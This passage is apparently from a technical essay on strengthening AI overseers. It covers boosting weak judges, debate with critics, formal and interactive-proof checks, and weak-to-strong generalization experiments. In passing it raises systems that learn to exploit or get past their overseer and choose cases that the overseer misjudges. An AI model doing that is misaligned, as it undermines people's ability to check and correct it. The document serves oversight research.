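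|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 63% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 33% | 67% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 22% | 75% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 42% | 42% | 76% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 43% | 73% | 73% |

All five judges therefore keep an edge under equal weighting, even without a critic. But this weighting is easier for the judges than one a booster might choose, because it treats all wrong answers alike. On the puzzles, judges who accepted a wrong answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule without testing it properly. A booster would increase the weight of the puzzles where the proposer's rule was most convincing.

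The proposer's defense can also change which kind of mistake a judge makes without reducing mistakes much overall. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it accepted about 41% of wrong answers and rejected 35% of right ones. After it read the defense, it accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected only 4% of right ones. Its accuracy barely changed when right and wrong answers are weighted equally.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. According to a review by another language model, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, which has no critic, but in only 31% under debate. In the three successful pairings, the judge improved greatly and scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that it also takes on many of the critic's mistakes. The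 critic paired with Opus 4.5 endorsed about half of the wrong answers itself, so a booster would soon need a different critic.

A critic may be useful even if it is worse at the task than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticize a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the small model alone solved 40% and the stronger model alone solved 71.7%. With the small model's criticism, the stronger model solved 75%, which is only two more problems and could easily be chance.

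The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, are more convincing. At least one of sixteen unaided attempts was right on 83.8% of questions, compared with 90.4% for sixteen attempts revised after criticism. Each revised attempt uses the strong model twice, so it is fairer to compare sixteen unaided attempts with eight revised ones, which still reached 86.4%. But an overseer would still have to recognize which attempt was right.

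The quality of the critiques also matters. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, sixteen revised attempts reached 83.3%, slightly below the unaided result. To train the strong model on good critiques, they kept only those that led to a correct revision, which again requires knowing the correct answers.

### Where a reliable edge could come from

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the stronger model judged answers correctly more often (76–91%) than it solved the problems (60–74%). Debate still failed in two of the pairings, so this advantage alone wasn't enough, but it suggests that an overseer can be less capable than the system it judges.

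Formal checks can provide a more dependable edge. FormalJudge, a system by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model only to extract simple facts about what an agent did, and a logic solver does the reasoning. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The agent spends only $750, but it books the hotel from March 15 and the flight arrives on March 16. A language model might miss the one-day difference, but a solver that has the dates and the rule will always detect it.

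On the deception records, this system was right 91–96% of the time for every size of agent. On two other benchmarks, it was right 64–84% of the time, compared with 53–74% for a language model judging directly. That judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the three models that supplied the labels. The system's remaining errors came mainly from extracting the facts and from turning the user's request into rules, and a proof does not protect against a missing rule.

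For some tasks, we can prove that the overseer has an edge on every case. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses to defend it. One example is Freivalds' test, which checks the product of two large matrices without repeating the multiplication. The checker multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones, then compares the results. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time, wherever the errors are.

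A single test of this kind is enough to satisfy the weak learning assumption. Suppose the overseer rejects every product that fails and a third of those that pass, chosen at random. It then accepts a correct product with probability 2/3 and rejects a wrong one with probability at least 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Since it is right about each product with probability at least 2/3, its expected accuracy is at least 2/3 on every weighting. In practice it would be simpler to repeat the test and reject after any failure. Five independent tests accept a wrong product with probability at most 1/32.

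Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person doing the checking. If that person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and a true claim must pass five checks, the claim may be rejected about 10% of the time. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. The method also needs a proven limit on how often each check passes a false claim, and nobody can currently prove one for a question such as whether a research plan is safe.

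Smooth boosting, which caps the weight of every case, needs a weaker assumption. With a cap of ten, the hard programs in the first example can have at most half the weight, and the judge remains 67.5% accurate. But this cap guarantees only an error of at most 10%, and the judge's error is already 7.75%. A cap of twenty guarantees at most 5%, but it lets the hard programs take all the weight. A system that can choose its cases may also learn to choose those that smooth boosting leaves misjudged.

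### Measuring the smallest edge

We can test how close an overseer comes to meeting the assumption by reweighting a labeled set of cases against it:

1. Collect cases with labels from a better source than the overseer, such as flaws that testers planted on purpose. Include many cases that earlier overseers got wrong.
2. Decide in advance how the overseer may change between rounds, for example by retraining or with new tools, and set a cap on the weights.
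3. Divide the cases into a training set and a test set.
4. Let a booster reweight the training set, and produce a new version of the overseer for each weighting.
5. Apply the same reweighting rule to the test set, using its labels and the earlier versions' verdicts, and measure the new version's accuracy there.
6. Repeat until the edge stops falling, then measure the lowest edge again on fresh cases.

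The last step is necessary because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low. The test set must also be large. With a cap of ten, 1,000 weighted cases may carry only as much information as 100 equally weighted ones, so the standard error could be as high as five percentage points. We might need 25,000 cases to distinguish an edge of two points from zero with reasonable confidence. The 119 puzzles in the Opus 4.5 experiment could carry as little information as 12 equally weighted ones.

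Recchia and colleagues' first study allows a rough version of this calculation. Suppose the overseer can use the participants' answers, always accept the model's answer, or always reject it. The hardest mixture of questions puts about 57% of the weight on those the model got wrong. On that mixture, the participants' answers and always rejecting are each right about 57% of the time, so the smallest edge over chance is about seven points. This figure averages over all the questions the model got right and all those it got wrong. If the booster could also reweight individual questions within those two groups, the smallest edge would be the same or smaller.

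A low result may be due to the training method rather than the cases. A high result applies only to the kinds of cases in the set, so if a system may learn to exploit its overseer, the set should include outputs from a model trained to get past that overseer. New outputs should be added whenever the model or the overseer changes.

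## Experiments that boost weak AI supervisors

At least two research groups have tried AdaBoost, or something close to it, on AI supervisors. Both worked in a setting called weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The OpenAI team wanted to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small language model in place of the people.

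The small model, or teacher, first trains on correct labels. It then labels new examples, and a much larger model, the student, trains on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. Rewarding the student for confident predictions raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modeling, where a model learns which chatbot answers people prefer.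 Of the three kinds of task they tried, reward modeling is the closest to an overseer's job.

In weak-to-strong generalization, "weak" and "strong" describe models, not learning procedures. Boosting needs nothing more capable than the weak learner, because its accuracy comes from combining many of that learner's hypotheses. Weak-to-strong generalization may have only one teacher, and the extra accuracy comes from what the student learned before it saw the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues warn that this kind of generalization may be easier today than later, because current models were trained on a great deal of human-level work and no such record exists of superhuman work. Future models may also be better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes.

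### Why disagreement can measure improvement

Suppose a teacher gives programs risk scores between 0 and 1, and every program in some group has a true score of 0.5. The teacher gives half of the group 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The student can't tell the two halves apart, so it has to give every program in the group the same score, and the score that best fits the teacher's labels is 0.6. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.10 and the student's is 0.01. The difference, 0.09, equals the mean squared disagreement between teacher and student.

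Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

The student must choose the available rule that fits the teacher's labels with the least squared error. The available rules must include the true rule and any mixture of two available rules. The mixture condition holds, for example, when training adjusts only the final linear layer of a network.

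The proof is short. Let f be the true rule, g the teacher and s the student. Write ‖g − f‖² for the mean squared difference between two rules and ⟨a, b⟩ for the average product of a and b. Then

‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩.

The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving s slightly towards f would bring s closer to g. The student can make that move, because it only mixes s with f, but s is already as close to g as possible.

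The result is attractive because disagreement can be measured without correct labels. However, the student removes only the errors it can't reproduce. If the teacher had given the whole group 0.7, the student would have learned 0.7 and not improved on the teacher. A student flexible enough to match every label wouldn't improve on the teacher either. If the teacher consistently misjudges a kind of program that the student can recognize, the student may learn the entire error.

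Li and Cai (2026) report in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that later theory has extended the result beyond squared error and examined which of a teacher's errors different students inherit. They also show how much depends on the true rule being available to the student. In one of their examples, two situations look identical to anyone without correct labels, with a disagreement of 1 in both, but the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one and 1 higher in the other.

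Charikar and colleagues suggested combining several teachers, hoping the gain would be close to the sum of the teachers' separate disagreements. They left open how to do this.

### AdaBoost with GPT-2 as the weak learner

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, compared bagging with two kinds of boosting. They turned SciQ, a set of science exam questions, into a task in which the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. The teachers trained on 10,000 correctly labeled question-answer pairs, then labeled another 10,000 for the students. The researchers split the questions between the two sets without regard to difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether any gain would persist on harder questions.

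The teachers in this table are copies of GPT-2 small, and the students are larger versions of GPT-2. Gradient boosting trains each new model to reduce the remaining error in the earlier models' combined output.

| Teachers | Teachers' accuracy | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model (bagging experiment) | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 models, bagging | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
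| One model (boosting experiment) | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Three models, AdaBoost | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Three models, gradient boosting | 69.5% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 67.9% |

AdaBoost improved the teacher by 0.1 points and made every student slightly worse. With 2,000 test pairs, however, the standard error of each figure is about one point, and the two single-model teachers differ by 2.4 points. The results are therefore better evidence that AdaBoost had no large benefit than that it did harm.

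The three AdaBoost models had accuracies of 68.5%, 63.8% and 52.0%. The weak learning assumption concerns accuracy on the reweighted examples, so the last figure can't establish that the third model failed to meet it. Suppose the first model is right about 68.5% of the training pairs, and a second corrects 70% of its mistakes but is right about only 44% of the rest. The second model's ordinary accuracy is 52%, but its accuracy on AdaBoost's new weights is 57%. However, Sang and colleagues found that during training the second and third models struggled to reduce their loss on the reweighted examples, which suggests that they did little or no better than chance on them. This may be because SciQ tests knowledge, and giving more weight to a chemistry question doesn't help a model that never learned the relevant fact.

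Three models may also be too few for voting to change much. Under AdaBoost's usual formula, the first model's vote would have a weight of about 0.39. If the other two were 60% and 55% accurate on their weighted examples, their weights would add up to only 0.30, so they could never outvote the first.

Giving the teacher better information worked much better than reweighting. In a separate experiment, the teacher was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. When an untrained copy of the 7-billion-parameter student supplied background knowledge for each question, the teacher's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Voting over 11 such runs raised the teacher's accuracy to 76.8% and the student's to 85.1%. Debate between two copies of the larger model didn't help, leaving the teacher at 66.7% after three rounds.

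### Reweighting the parts of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapt AdaBoost to this by giving each token in the training answers its own weight.

In each round, the algorithm samples tokens according to their weights and trains a new copy of the weak model, called an expert, to predict only those tokens. It then raises the weights of the tokens that the expert gets wrong. When the algorithm answers a new question, each expert assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the algorithm averages these probabilities, weighted by the experts' votes. It then chooses a token, adds it to the answer, and repeats the process. The experiments used at most five experts, with the number chosen on a validation set.

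AdaBoost needs a weighted error below one half, which may be too strict when there are thousands of possible tokens. The new condition is that an expert's weighted error ε_t must be below ε_pre, the error of the same model before this training. An expert's vote is

ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) + ln(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre)),

which is positive exactly when the condition holds.

Agrawal and colleagues try to prove that the training error then falls exponentially, but the proof fails because it requires each round to multiply the bound by a number below one. In their formula, that number is (1 − ε_t)/(1 − ε_pre), which is above one whenever the expert meets the condition. If ε_pre is 80% and every expert errs on 70% of the weighted tokens, the bound after five rounds is 7.6, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed one. The condition is also too weak, because Schapire's three-label learner,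 which no method can boost, would easily meet a 20% accuracy requirement.

The algorithm may still work in practice. The version published in 2026 reports these accuracies for experts with 3 billion parameters and students with 7 billion, all from the Qwen2.5 family. ARC contains science exam questions, Quartz contains questions about how one quantity affects another, and Math-mc contains mathematics problems.

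| Questions | One expert | Several experts | Student of one expert | Student of several | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random split | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Quartz, random split | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-mc, random split | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| ARC, hard questions | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
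| Quartz, hard questions | 81.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

In the random split, the experts train on one half of the questions, with correct labels, and then label the other half. The student trains on both halves, so it also sees correct labels, unlike the student models in Burns et al.

Averaging more models doesn't by itself explain the gains. In one comparison on Quartz with the random split, five experts with equal votes scored 76.0%, below the 81.3% of a single expert. But the equal vote always used five experts, while the weighted version could use fewer if that worked better on the validation set. This may explain part of the difference between the two voting methods.

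The preprint also reports that ordinary AdaBoost raised accuracy on the yes-or-no version of SciQ by an average of 6.5% with a random split and 3% on hard questions. Sang and colleagues had found almost no benefit with the same algorithm on the same dataset, and the reason for the difference isn't clear from the published figures.

### Questions harder than the labeled ones

The test with hard questions is more realistic, because people can usually label easy cases more reliably. In it, the experts get correct labels only for easy questions and then label the hard ones for the student. For ARC and Quartz, the researchers rated a question as hard if small models trained on other questions tended to get it wrong. Rating questions this way requires correct answers to the hard ones, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

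Using several experts also helped on hard questions, though less. On ARC, it raised the performance gap recovered from 29% to 45% on hard questions, compared with 51% to 87% with the random split. A student trained only on the easy questions and their correct labels reached 45.4% accuracy on the hard ones, and adding labels from a single expert did not change that. Adding labels from several experts raised it by only about one point. The student also improved on hard Math-mc problems, by 3.9 points according to the table in the published paper but by 1.2 according to its text.

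A larger set of experiments on Quartz used Pythia, an older family of small models, in 15 pairings of expert and student, with each result averaged over three runs. The reweighting is designed to improve token prediction, and on hard questions the combined experts predicted more tokens correctly than a single expert in all 15 pairings. But they chose the right answer less often in 14 pairings, and their accuracy fell by an average of one point across all 15. The students still improved in 13 pairings, by an average of 0.8 points. Many of the experts scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give, so these results are weak evidence about experts that reliably beat guessing.

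Boosting theory gives no reason to expect success on the hard questions, because they aren't in the booster's training set. Weak learners can beat chance on every weighting of the easy questions and still do no better than chance on the hard ones.

### Weights based on accuracy and weights based on mistakes

Weaver, which estimates verifiers' accuracy mainly from how often they agree, also gives weak supervisors unequal votes. It needs few correct labels, whereas AdaBoost needs one for every training case. But Weaver weights each verifier by its overall accuracy, while AdaBoost weights each hypothesis by its accuracy when the cases that earlier hypotheses got wrong count for more.

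Suppose verifier A is 80% accurate, B is an exact copy of A, and C is 60% accurate but is right wherever A is wrong. If all three were independent, the best voting weight for each would depend only on its overall accuracy. The table compares those weights, scaled to match AdaBoost's formula, with the weights AdaBoost would give if it received the verifiers in the order A, B, C.

| Verifier | Overall accuracy | Vote based on overall accuracy | AdaBoost's vote |
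|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B | 80% | 0.69 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The first method counts A's mistakes twice. AdaBoost ignores A's copy and gives C a much larger vote, because C is right about 75% of the reweighted cases. C alone still can't overrule A, so AdaBoost would need at least one more useful verifier to improve the combined verdict.

Weaver also uses existing verifiers, so it can't remove a blind spot they all share, whereas a booster would at least train the next verifier on the cases they missed.

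### The most accurate teacher may not be the best one

Both kinds of weight are meant to make the supervisors' combined verdict accurate. Li and Cai show that accuracy is the wrong goal if the verdicts are used to train a student model, because the student doesn't learn all of a supervisor's errors.

In the earlier group of programs, whose true risk score is 0.5, the first teacher gives half of them 0.9 and the rest 0.3, for a squared error of 0.10. A second teacher gives all of them 0.7, for an error of 0.04. The second teacher is more accurate, but its student also learns 0.7 and has the same error of 0.04. The first teacher's student learns the average, 0.6, and has an error of only 0.01.

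The weights that make the combination of the two teachers most accurate give the first teacher only 20% of the vote. A student trained on that combination learns a score of 0.68, with an error of about 0.032. Its error would have been smaller if it had been trained on the first teacher alone. Li and Cai measure how much error a choice of weights adds to what the student would have with correct labels. They prove that weights chosen for accuracy can add more error than the best weights by an arbitrarily large factor.

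The experiments on language models hint at the same effect. In one comparison by Sang and colleagues, combining 13 layers of GPT-2 medium produced a more accurate teacher than bagging seven copies of it (71.9% against 71.4%), but a less accurate XL student (73.1% against 73.8%). The Pythia students also improved while their teachers got worse. These differences are all small, and Li and Cai's experiments use only synthetic data. Their theorems apply to students that learn by a linear method with squared error, such as a final layer trained on fixed features, but not to the full training of a language model.

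Within those limits, they show that a modest number of correct labels can identify the best teacher, while unlabeled data can't. Training a linear student on a mixture of two teachers' labels produces the same mixture of the students trained on each teacher's labels alone. One can therefore train a student on each teacher's labels and use the correct labels to choose the weights for combining the students. With m teachers and n correct labels between −1 and 1, the expected extra squared error from choosing imperfect weights is at most (m − 1)/n, if everything except the correct labels is known exactly. For five teachers and 400 labels, that is 0.01.

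Accuracy is still what matters for an overseer that only approves or rejects outputs. But many overseers also provide the training signal for the next model. In that role, a boosted panel might train a worse model than a single overseer would, even if the panel is more accurate.

### Too few rounds to test the guarantee

Burns and colleagues' basic experiment doesn't use boosting, and Weaver doesn't train new verifiers in response to earlier mistakes. The other two projects use AdaBoost's algorithm, but neither comes close to testing its guarantee.

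Sang and colleagues' AdaBoost experiment and EnsemW2S ran too few rounds for their success or failure to count for or against the boosting theorem. Suppose every model in Sang and colleagues' experiment had matched the first one's accuracy of 68.5% on its weighted examples. The theorem would then guarantee zero errors on the 10,000 training pairs after 126 rounds. After three rounds, it guarantees only that the vote is wrong on at most 80% of them, which a coin flip would easily achieve. Five rounds, the limit in EnsemW2S, would lower this bound to 69%.

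The experiments provide some evidence about the theorem's main assumption. The later GPT-2 models had difficulty reducing their training loss, which suggests that reweighting a fixed set of examples may not be enough to produce a new, useful teacher. Measuring each model's accuracy on fresh examples with the same reweighting would test this more directly, and even three rounds would be enough to find an early collapse in accuracy.

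Even a much longer run would give little theoretical guarantee of how well the boosted panel judges new cases. GPT-2 small has more than 100 million adjustable parameters, and for hypotheses that flexible, 10,000 training pairs are too few to give a useful bound on errors in new cases.
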